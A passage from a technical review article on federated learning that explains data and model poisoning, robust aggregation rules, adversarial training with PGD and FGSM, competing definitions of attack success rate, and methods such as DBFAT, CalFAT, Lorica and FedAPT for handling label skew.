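# Adversarial training as a defence against poisoning in federated learning

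## Federated learning, poisoning and the meaning of attack success

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each client (a phone, hospital or bank, for example) trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting parameters to a central server, which merges them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training and often private. By 2021, Google was using the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, as Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues note in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021).

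Federated learning keeps each client's data private, so the server cannot check it. A client can therefore poison the shared model, either to damage it or to plant a backdoor in it, by training on false data or sending false parameters. Researchers developed adversarial training to defend trained models against inputs altered to fool them, and later tried it against poisoning. Whether it helps depends a good deal on what one measures, and papers use "attack success rate" for at least three different quantities.

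### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. At the start of a round the server holds parameters $w_t$. It picks a random group of clients $S_t$ (a tenth of them in most of McMahan and colleagues' experiments) and sends each one the current parameters. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, cuts them into small batches and runs stochastic gradient descent: for each batch it works out how the loss changes with the parameters, then moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. After a few passes over its data it has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends that back. The server takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

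$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. (The pseudo-code in the original paper divides by the data of all clients, including those who sat the round out, so its weights add up to one only when everybody takes part.)

Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return the values 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for some parameter, its new value is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8.

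How well this works depends on how the data are distributed across clients. The data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's dataset resembles a random sample from the pool, so that the loss on one client's data equals, on average, the loss on all the data. Real clients' data are rarely like this. One person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, so a client's loss can be a very bad guide to the overall loss. To test an extreme non-IID case, McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, which left most clients with only two digits. With the same settings for local training, a small convolutional network took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 rounds on the sorted data.

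Non-IID data make a malicious update harder to detect, because honest clients who hold different data send different updates. A client may also hold most of the examples of some class, which gives it unusual influence over how the model treats that class.

### Where an attack enters and what it is for

An evasion attack slightly changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong, without interfering with training. For example, small marks on a stop sign can make a classifier read it as a speed limit. Federated learning makes such attacks easier than most web services would. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that many participants own a copy of the global model and can compute its gradients directly.

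A poisoning attack corrupts training. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples or labels on a client, which then trains on them normally. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send any update it chooses. Model poisoning is much more powerful because data poisoning can only produce updates that some set of training data could generate. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the function max(x, y) as an example. Its gradient with respect to either variable is always 0 or 1, so a client that computes the gradient honestly can never return 50, whatever its training data, while a client under model poisoning can send 50 directly.

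In the three-client example above, suppose the client with 100 examples wants plain averaging to produce a parameter of 5.0. The other two clients contribute 0.6 between them, so it sends 44, and its one-tenth weight supplies the missing 4.4. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that whatever fixed non-zero weights the server uses, one malicious client that knows the other updates can make the result any vector it likes. ("Byzantine" is the distributed-computing term for a participant that may send anything.) An attacker without that knowledge can still come close late in training, when honest clients hardly move the model. As Kim and colleagues describe, it multiplies the difference between the model it wants and the current one by the inverse of its weight, which would be ten here.

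Breaking into devices is expensive, though. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that in systems with thousands to billions of phones, a realistic attacker controls at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Earlier attack papers had assumed up to 25%, which for a keyboard with a billion installations means 250 million phones. At the lower shares, and with plain averaging, data poisoning reduced accuracy on a federated handwriting dataset from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning reduced it to 73.4%. These experiments tested for a general loss of accuracy, and a backdoor may require changing less of the model. The percentages are also of little use for a small network of hospitals, where one dishonest member out of five is 20% of the clients.

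Attackers poison models for different purposes. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on inputs in general. It can be hard to notice, because an operator who sees 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that the model would have reached 85% without the attack. A targeted attack is meant to change the model's output on particular inputs or classes and leave the rest unaffected. A backdoor makes the model give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever some feature is present. The feature may be an artificial trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of an image, or a natural one, such as a striped wall behind a car.

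*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) draws a practical distinction between targeted poisoning and triggered backdoors. In targeted poisoning, as the paper uses the term, the attacker chooses a particular victim image in advance and never modifies it. A trigger works on many images, but someone has to add it to them when the model is in use. Attacks also differ in how they treat labels. A dirty-label attack relabels the poisoned examples as the target class, while a clean-label attack changes only the inputs, so inspecting the labels would not reveal it.

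### Aggregation rules and unlearning

The usual server-side defence is to replace the average with an aggregate that is less sensitive to outliers. Let $m$ be the number of clients in the round and $f$ the number of malicious ones.

The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter, the middle of the values that clients sent. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines both rules and proves error rates for them. Some implementations of the trimmed mean instead keep the values nearest the median. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, works on whole updates. It scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its $m - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and adopts the one with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires $2f + 2 < m$. Bulyan,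 from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to collect a set of plausible updates, then averages, for each parameter, the values near the median of that set. Bulyan needs $m \geq 4f + 3$.

If four honest clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and an attacker sends 100, the mean is 20.8. The median is 1.1, as is the trimmed mean after dropping one value at each end, and Krum with $f = 1$ also picks 1.1. Bulyan would need two more clients for its guarantee to apply. In the 51-client experiments in *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), the limit is 24 malicious clients for Krum and 12 for Bulyan.

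A more careful attacker would send a less extreme value than 100. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) measures malicious changes in standard deviations of the honest updates and keeps them small enough to pass. Krum is particularly vulnerable because it relies on one overall distance, which can miss small changes spread over many parameters. Bulyan's second stage is designed to address this weakness. The rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clients and non-IID data. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6%, the median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. Krum's low accuracy is less surprising given that it keeps only one client's update per round and discards the rest.

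In federated unlearning, a client asks the server after training to remove the influence of certain data, perhaps under a legal right to deletion. The server then tries to produce the model it would have had without those data. Retraining from scratch does this exactly but requires a full training run. Other methods approximate the result with less computation: FedEraser adjusts stored past updates, FedU estimates the influence of the deleted data and subtracts it, and SIFU returns to an earlier point in training, adds noise and trains briefly from there. *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as a model whose outputs differ from those of a retrained model by less than a small tolerance on every input. A malicious client can misuse the procedure because it chooses which of its data the server must unlearn.

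### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on the training examples. Adversarial training asks for the loss to stay small when somebody alters each example in the worst permitted way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

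Here $x$ is an input with correct label $y$, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\delta$ is the alteration. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the permitted alterations, usually those that change each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, which in practice projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates in small steps. The outer minimisation trains the model on the altered inputs that the attack finds. If the inner maximum were near zero everywhere, no permitted alteration could fool the model.

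Nobody does that well on natural images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack is usually close to zero. Zizzo and colleagues were the first to run adversarial training on federated clients, which they did to resist evasion. The ordinary FedAvg model they trained on handwritten characters classified 82.6% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% of adversarial ones.

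The adversarial training objective contains no poisoned data and no malicious clients, but there is an intuitive reason to expect it to help against them. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the intuition that a trigger is also a change to an input. If a model classifies a picture as a dog under every small change, and adding the trigger is a small change, then the model still classifies the picture with the trigger as a dog.

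For one kind of poisoning there is a proof behind the intuition. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, consider an attacker who moves each training input by at most ε, leaves the labels correct, and hopes to ruin accuracy on clean data. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the original distribution and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ for the poisoned one. Then for any classifier $f$,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f, \mathcal{D}) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat{\mathcal{D}})$$

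where the left side is the ordinary expected loss on clean data and the right side is the worst-case loss on poisoned data. The reason is almost visual. If the attacker moved an image by no more than ε, the original lies within ε of the image the defender sees, so a model that does well everywhere in that neighbourhood does well on the original too. The defender's budget has to be at least as large as the attacker's, and one that is much larger makes the bound loose.

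Experiments also suggested that adversarial training could defend against backdoors. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor worked essentially every time after ordinary training, even when 5% of the data was corrupted. PGD adversarial training kept the backdoor's success rate at or below 5% at every level of corruption tested.

Still, the argument has gaps. A checkerboard patch may turn a black pixel white. This exceeds a common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 of the brightness range, so the objective gives no guarantee against the patch. Tao and colleagues' theorem assumes correct labels, but a dirty-label attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the wrong class, and adversarial training will then try to make the model robust in giving the wrong answer. Geiping and colleagues point out that the inner maximisation attacks a fixed model, whereas a poisoner chooses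 data with the whole future training run in mind, and they had to redesign the procedure to reflect that. A more basic problem in federated learning is that a model-poisoning client need not follow the objective, which only describes what honest clients do with their data.

### Three quantities called attack success rate

In the evasion literature, attack success is the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies under a stated attack method and budget, which equals one minus robust accuracy. Some evaluations count only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model has 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, the attack success rate is 60% by the first definition and 50% by the second, assuming that the inputs it originally misclassified stay misclassified.

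For backdoors, the attempt is an input with the trigger added and the result is the attacker's target class. Lu and colleagues define the rate as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to } y_t}{\text{all triggered inputs from other classes}}$$

where $y_t$ is the target class. Leaving out inputs that already belong to $y_t$ matters more than it seems to. With ten equally common classes, a perfect model that ignored the trigger altogether would otherwise score 10%, because a tenth of the inputs really are in the target class. Gao and colleagues define the rate without mentioning the exclusion, but several of their CIFAR-10 results lie below 3% at about 82% clean accuracy, which would be hard to achieve with target-class images in the count. Even with the exclusion, the floor is above zero. A model that errs on 20% of clean images and spreads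 its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes sends about 2% of the other images to the target class with no backdoor present.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses specific inputs in advance, and the attack success rate is the share of them that the trained model misclassifies. The strict version counts only inputs that the model gives the label the attacker wanted. The looser version counts any wrong label, so it includes errors the model would have made without the attack.

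These rates can change independently. The example below uses invented numbers. Model A comes from ordinary training with honest clients. Model B comes from federated adversarial training in which a malicious client planted a backdoor and also targeted 40 specific images. The test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes.

| What the test counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images classified correctly, of 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 820 (82%) |
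| Adversarial examples misclassified, of 1,000 | 990 (99%) | 520 (52%) |
| Triggered images sent to the target class, of 900 | 9 (1%) | 864 (96%) |
| Chosen victims misclassified, of 40 | 2 (5%) | 26 (65%) |

Model B does far better than Model A on the evasion measure, and someone reporting only that row could fairly say that adversarial training had nearly halved attack success. But anyone who knows the trigger can control Model B almost completely. A real attack has produced a similar result. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested adversarial training against a backdoor called Grond on three CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy against PGD rose significantly, but the backdoor's success rate did not fall. This is more surprising because the trigger was itself a kind of adversarial perturbation, which adversarial training ought to handle best.

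The last row of the table has a further difficulty, which is its size. An observed rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ independent attempts has an approximate 95% interval of

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 26 successes in 40 targets, the standard error is 0.075 and the 95% interval is 65% plus or minus 15 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 49% to 78%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 350 targets. Backdoor success rates are usually more precise because they are measured on more images. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 9,000 images outside any given target class, so a measured rate of 65% has a margin of about one point.

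A difference between two success rates is harder to estimate precisely than a single rate. Suppose a defence reduces an attack's successes from 26 of 40 targets to 20 of 40, with a fresh set of targets each time. The success rate falls by 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 6 points to a fall of 36, so the defence may have had no effect. Testing the defended and undefended models on the same 40 targets can help, because the analysis can then look only at the targets whose outcome changed. Even zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate of up to 7%.

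These margins assume that targets are independent, but targets in poisoning experiments often share a training run, and attacks within a run tend to succeed or fail together. With 40 targets spread over eight runs of five, and a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes in the same run, the 40 targets give about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the margin on a 65% success rate grows from 15 percentage points to about 26. Similarly, the one-point margin on a backdoor rate from one trained model applies only to that model, however many test images are used. A second run with a different random seed may give a rate well outside that margin.

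## Running adversarial training on federated clients

Federated adversarial training (FAT) leaves the server's side of federated averaging alone and changes what the clients do with their batches. One round runs as follows:

1. The selected clients receive the current global model.
2. Each client takes a batch of $N$ examples from its own data and turns $K$ of them into adversarial examples, using PGD or the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It attacks its own current copy of the model and keeps the correct labels.
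3. The client takes a training step on the mixture of $K$ adversarial and $N-K$ clean examples. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for its other batches, usually for a few passes over its data.
4. The client sends its new parameters to the server.
5. The server takes the usual weighted average and starts the next round.

For step 3, Zizzo and colleagues write the gradient on one batch as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L\big(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\big) + \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} \nabla_\theta L\big(\theta, x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\big)$$

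With $K = 0$ the client does ordinary training, and with $K = N$ it trains only on adversarial examples. Values in between keep some clean images in every batch, and training can be quite sensitive to the choice of $K$.

The adversarial examples never leave the client, and there would be little point in sending them. A perturbation is a change to one particular input on one particular client, so the average of two clients' perturbations is not an attack on anything. Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization*, put this formally. If $\delta_k$ stands for the perturbations on client $k$ and $f_k$ for its loss, the $n$ clients together solve

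$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_k \in \mathcal{S}_k} f_k(\theta, \delta_k)$$

Each $\delta_k$ appears in only one client's loss, so the maximisation splits into $n$ separate problems and clients only have to communicate $\theta$. Some earlier federated methods for min-max problems averaged the inner variable across clients as well. Yashwanth and colleagues compared the two approaches on a text classification task with ten clients, where a small network generated the perturbations. Giving each client its own generator instead of a shared one raised accuracy on the worst-performing client from 34.1% to 38.2%, but lowered mean accuracy from 55.6% to 54.5%. They measured accuracy only on clean text, so the experiment does not show how either approach affects robust accuracy.

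### Making an adversarial example

FGSM takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

PGD takes shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

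The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the permitted range $B(x,\varepsilon)$. PGD normally starts from a random point in that range, unlike the older basic iterative method, which starts from the image itself (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*).

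An attack on a linear classifier can be worked out by hand. Suppose the classifier has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and no bias term, and outputs +1 when $w \cdot x$ is positive. The input $x = (0.3, 0.2)$ has true label +1. Its margin (the label times the score) is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the classifier is correct. Now suppose the attacker has a maximum-norm budget of ε = 0.2, meaning each coordinate can change by up to 0.2. The attacker lowers the first coordinate, because its weight is positive, and raises the second, because its weight is negative. This gives (0.1, 0.4), whose margin is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the classifier now outputs −1. The margin fell by 0.6, which equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 3.

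To see what training on that point changes, suppose the loss is the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, and the learning rate is 1. A step on the clean input moves the weights to (2.12, −0.92), and a step on the adversarial input moves them to (2.05, −0.78). Both steps raise the clean margin by about the same amount, to 0.45 or 0.46. However, the clean step also raises the sum of the absolute weights to 3.04, which lets the attacker lower the margin slightly more, so the margin under attack improves only to −0.16. The adversarial step cuts the sum to 2.84 and brings the margin under attack to −0.11. In this small example, the margin under attack becomes positive after three adversarial steps in total, compared with five clean steps.

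FGSM finds the exact worst point for a linear model because the gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a single long step may stop increasing the loss partway. PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, which requires more computation.

### What the extra steps cost

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the input. An ordinary training step needs one such pair of passes. If a client runs $S$ steps of PGD on $K$ of its $N$ examples, a batch costs about

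$$1 + S\,\frac{K}{N}$$

pairs. (The true figure is a little lower, since the attack can skip the gradients of the weights.) Ten-step PGD on every example costs 11 times as much as ordinary training, while FGSM on every example only doubles the cost.

These multiples matter because clients are often phones or other small devices. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) timed conventional FAT on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built into self-driving vehicles. One pass over the local data took 1,130 seconds with a mid-sized vision transformer of about 85 million parameters. At that rate, the paper's schedule of 50 rounds with five local passes each would take the device about 78 hours.

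Clients can reduce the computation by training against a simpler attack. Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, chose FGSM for this reason when they trained classifiers for brain-computer interfaces on electroencephalogram recordings, with one person's recordings per client. On a dataset with six kinds of imagined movement, adding FGSM training to federated averaging raised accuracy under attacks with full access to the model from 10.3% to 20.3%, but lowered clean accuracy from 35.5% to 26.1%. Guessing would give 16.7%, so the gain hardly justified the loss. On a two-class dataset, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.6% under attack and from 77.2% to 79.2% on clean recordings. Clients recovered much of the clean accuracy on the six-class data by computing their network's normalisation statistics separately for each batch and not sharing the normalisation parameters during training, which suggests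 that differences between people's recordings caused much of the loss.

Another option is to run fewer PGD steps. When Qi and colleagues raised the strength of the training attack (apparently the number of PGD steps) from 3 to 15, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.7% to 59.1%. It had already reached 57.5% at a strength of 10, and raising the strength from 10 to 15 lowered clean accuracy from 60.8% to 57.4%.

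### Centralised and federated training compared

In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues trained the same models once on pooled data and once on 51 clients, replacing half of each batch with adversarial examples. The cost column below shows the results of the formula above for their settings.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 0.15 | 8/255 |
| PGD steps and step size | 40 of 0.01 | 15 of 0.01 | 10 of 2/255 |
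| Cost per batch (ordinary training = 1) | 21 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Robust accuracy, centralised | 92.76% | 80.35% | 38.58% |
| Robust accuracy, federated | 90.92% | 69.41% | 35.59% |
| Clean accuracy, centralised | 99.15% | 89.33% | 75.20% |
| Clean accuracy, federated | 99.09% | 88.67% | 70.29% |

Federated training lowered robust accuracy by two or three points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by eleven on Fashion-MNIST, where clean accuracy hardly changed. The paper doesn't explain the larger drop and reports each result as a single figure, with no measure of spread, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Still, clean accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how much robustness a federated model has lost.

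The conditions were also close to ideal for federated training. The clients held equal amounts of data, all of them took part in every round, and in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST runs they sent in their models after every batch, which left the models no time to diverge. On handwritten characters from 3,500 writers, with only three clients training in each round, the best federated model reached 33.7% robust and 72.3% clean accuracy, against 37.2% and 82.1% for centralised training. Zizzo and colleagues could not use the usual shares of adversarial examples from the start of this experiment, because training then failed to converge.

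### Label skew and drift

Label skew, where clients hold classes in different proportions, does far more damage than splitting the data evenly. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) spread CIFAR-10 over 100 clients and trained ten of them per round. Moving from IID to non-IID data reduced the clean accuracy of ordinary federated averaging from 78.8% to 61.1%. With PGD training, clean accuracy fell from 58.8% to 15.3%, and robust accuracy against 20-step PGD fell from 26.1% to 13.0%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The size of this drop is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper, apparently on the same images, gives PGD training 46.8% clean and 26.8% robust accuracy on non-IID data. Clean accuracy falls in both comparisons, but the model in the second remains usable.

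In *FedAPT*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial training suffers more than ordinary training because of what they call a class information gap. An attack on the finished model can push an image towards any class, but a client that holds only cats and dogs will mostly generate cats that the model mistakes for dogs, and vice versa. Its training therefore does little for the boundary between cats and frogs. In their example, 100 classes are split across ten clients, ten classes each, so only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs of classes are ever together on the same client. Ordinary training has the same gap, but it only needs the boundaries to be roughly in the right place, whereas robustness needs a clear distance on both sides of each boundary.

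Client drift reduces robustness further. Between averaging rounds, each client's model moves towards one that suits its own data, and the client generates its adversarial examples against that drifting model. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) attributes much of the lost robustness to these local attacks, which make the clients' training problems differ more from one another. Zhang and colleagues suspect something similar. Adversarial examples take more passes to fit than clean ones, and a client with few images of frogs also generates few adversarial images of frogs, so its model falls further behind on the classes it has little data for.

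More frequent averaging would limit the drift, but each average requires a round of communication. Zhang and colleagues settled on five local passes per round for clients with 500 images from five classes. Convergence was extremely slow with two passes. It was also slow with twenty, probably because the models overfitted to local data.

### Repairs for label skew

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, DBFAT (decision boundary based federated adversarial training), changes the client's loss in two ways. It gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary, and it uses the global model as a teacher. To estimate how close example $i$ lies to the boundary, the client counts the PGD steps $d_i$ needed to make the model misclassify it. In a batch of $m$ examples, the weight is

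$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j}$$

Three examples that take 1, 3 and 6 steps get weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The client then minimises

$$\rho \cdot \text{CE}\big(f^{\text{loc}}(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \beta \cdot \text{KL}\big(f^{\text{loc}}(x_{\text{adv}}) \,\|\, f^{\text{glo}}(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss. The KL term measures how far the local model's output on the adversarial image is from the global model's output on the clean one, and β sets its weight. The global model is an average over clients with different classes, so it contains information about classes this client lacks. The KL term stops local training from erasing that information.

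On non-IID CIFAR-10, DBFAT reached 52.2% clean accuracy and 27.0% accuracy against 20-step PGD, a large improvement on the collapsed PGD run. AVMixup, a data-mixing method and the best of the other defences tested, is a more sensible comparison. It reached 48.2% and 24.3%, so DBFAT's improvement over it was 4.0 and 2.7 points.

It is less clear why DBFAT works. Removing the weights lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.9, more than removing the teacher did. But the formula as printed gives nearly equal weights to all examples in a batch of normal size. If half of 64 examples take one step and half take ten, the weights are 0.997 and 0.972. Perhaps the code scales them differently.

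Calibration addresses label skew more directly. Suppose 90% of a client's images are cats and 10% are dogs. Its model can most easily lower the loss by favouring cats whatever the image shows, and averaging then mixes the biases of many such clients. Calibrated training adds the logarithm of each class's local frequency to that class's score before computing the loss. This gives cats an advantage of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ over dogs, so learning the bias itself doesn't lower the loss further. The offset is removed at test time. A class with no local examples drops out of the comparison, so local training no longer pushes its score down. *CalFAT* (2022) applies calibration to federated adversarial training.

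SFAT (slack federated adversarial training), the method of *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, relaxes the inner maximisation across clients without changing how classes are treated. A parameter α controls how far the overall objective departs from the full worst case. In practice, the average gives more weight to clients with a lower adversarial loss and less to those where the local attack has shifted the model most. This makes the client updates more consistent but reduces the influence of the hardest clients.

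A more direct fix is to make the data less skewed. When Dang and colleagues gave each client only two classes, clean accuracy fell from 66.2% with IID data to 26.7%, and robust accuracy fell from 51.5% to about 25% (the paper gives both 24.54% and 25.54%). They then had clients share data to balance their training sets. With 40% sharing, accuracy rose to 70.1% clean and 54.8% robust, slightly above the IID figures. Data sharing also outperformed CalFAT in their direct comparison, with clean accuracy of 68.5% against 64.7%. Its robust accuracy was 50.2%, which they describe as a 43.3% improvement. If that percentage is relative, CalFAT's robust accuracy was about 35%. The comparison is uneven, though, because CalFAT works without shared data, and hospitals that could pool 40% of their records would have much less need of federated learning.

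### Pre-trained models and transferred attacks

Work since 2025 mostly starts from a large pre-trained model and trains a small part of it, which changes the resources needed a good deal. In Lorica, Qi and colleagues freeze a vision transformer and add a low-rank correction $AB$ to its weights, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. They also freeze $A$, and train only $B$ and the final classification layer. For the mid-sized transformer, this reduces the trainable parameters from 84.8 million to about one million. Clients upload $B$ but keep their classification layers, so they share what they learn about resisting perturbations in general, while each client's classifier fits its own mix of classes. In a second phase, each client uses clean data to retrain a few layers, which are chosen so that retraining them loses little robustness.

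On a desktop graphics card, the upload time for the mid-sized model fell from 15 seconds to 0.8. Computing time on the Jetson fell proportionally much less, from 1,130 to 800 seconds per pass, because the client still has to run every PGD step through the whole network.

With 15 clients on CIFAR-10, Lorica reached 60.8% clean accuracy and 57.5% against PGD. The paper's headline gains of up to 55.0% in clean accuracy and 35.3% in robustness are relative, and on CIFAR-10 they match the gap to the weakest baseline, federated averaging with PGD training, which scored 39.3% and 42.5%. Lorica's scores were each about two points higher than those of Sylva, an earlier method by the same group, which scored 59.0% and 55.0%. The federated averaging baseline was more accurate under attack than on clean images, and on German traffic signs the gap was nearly nine points (69.0% against 60.2%). An attack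 that can leave an image unchanged should never improve accuracy, so the clean and attacked scores may not come from comparable tests. The main experiments also used mild label skew. Their Dirichlet parameter, which controls how unevenly classes fall across clients, was 10, while Zhang and colleagues had used 0.5, and lower values mean more skew.

FedAPT adapts CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text labels. Zhai and colleagues freeze CLIP and train only its prompts, which are small learned vectors added to the inputs of its layers, along with a generator that turns text prompts into visual ones. To close the class information gap, the server keeps a running average of label information from all clients, called a beacon, which the generator uses to produce prompts. So a client with ten classes has some information about the other clients' classes when it makes adversarial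 examples and trains on them.

Each client held ten classes that no other client had, with eight images per class, and trained with three-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. On ImageNet, robust accuracy against 100-step PGD was 28.4%, compared with 19.6% for the best alternative. The advantage shrank to 0.7 points when clients held 100 classes each and vanished when they held all 1,000, which fits the explanation that missing classes cause the problem. Removing the beacon reduced the gain by only 1.8 points on average across eleven datasets, so most of the improvement must come from the rest of the design. The budget is an eighth of the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10, and the CW attack lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 15.6%.

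*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, August 2026) studies a client that crafts adversarial inputs on its own model and uses them against other clients. These attacks transferred better between clients with similar data, with rank correlations of just over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets tested.

One defence combines PGD training with an input filter. The filter decomposes each image by singular value decomposition, $x = U\Sigma V^T$, and multiplies the singular values in $\Sigma$ by a learned mask, so the model can suppress components that attacks exploit. Clients weight clean and adversarial examples equally in the loss, and a further term limits drift by penalising distance from the global model. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, accuracy under one transferred attack rose from 47.5% with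 plain federated adversarial training to 56.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.5%. On non-IID Street View House Numbers, the same network's accuracy under attack rose only from 23.5% to 25.2%. Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was below 1% in every case.

These scores are much higher than the 27% that DBFAT reached against PGD, but they come from an easier test. A transferred attack uses gradients from another client's model, while PGD in the DBFAT tests used gradients from the model under attack. An attacker inside the federation has a copy of the global model, so they can usually run the stronger attack.

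### Which methods trust the clients

In the 51-client comparison above, every client was honest. DBFAT, CalFAT, SFAT, FedAPT, the data-sharing scheme and the brain-computer interface work also assume that clients carry out steps 2 and 3 as instructed. The malicious client in the August 2026 paper also trains honestly and attacks only with test inputs. A client that skips PGD to save its battery sends back parameters of the same shape as everyone else's. A method that gives extra weight to clients with low adversarial loss can be abused if the clients report that loss themselves.

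Lorica is the exception. Its server groups similar updates and discards those unusually far from their group's median. Qi and colleagues tested this with 5% to 15% of clients malicious. In a preliminary experiment with 15 clients, however, the one client that trained on flipped labels had parameters that overlapped with those of honest clients with unusual data.

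## Choosing the share of adversarial samples

The best share of adversarial samples ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across published experiments. The values vary partly because the tasks differ and partly because papers use similar words for different ratios.

### Four ratios with similar names

Besides the share of adversarial samples in a batch, $K/N$, papers report the weight of the adversarial term in the loss, the share of clients that train adversarially, and the attacker's share of clients or samples.

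The loss weight is the closest relative of $K/N$. Xiong and colleagues, for example, give the clean and adversarial losses equal weight. Write $r$ for $K/N$, and $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ for the average gradients on clean and adversarial examples. The average gradient of a mixed batch is then

$$(1-r)\, g_{\text{clean}} + r\, g_{\text{adv}}$$

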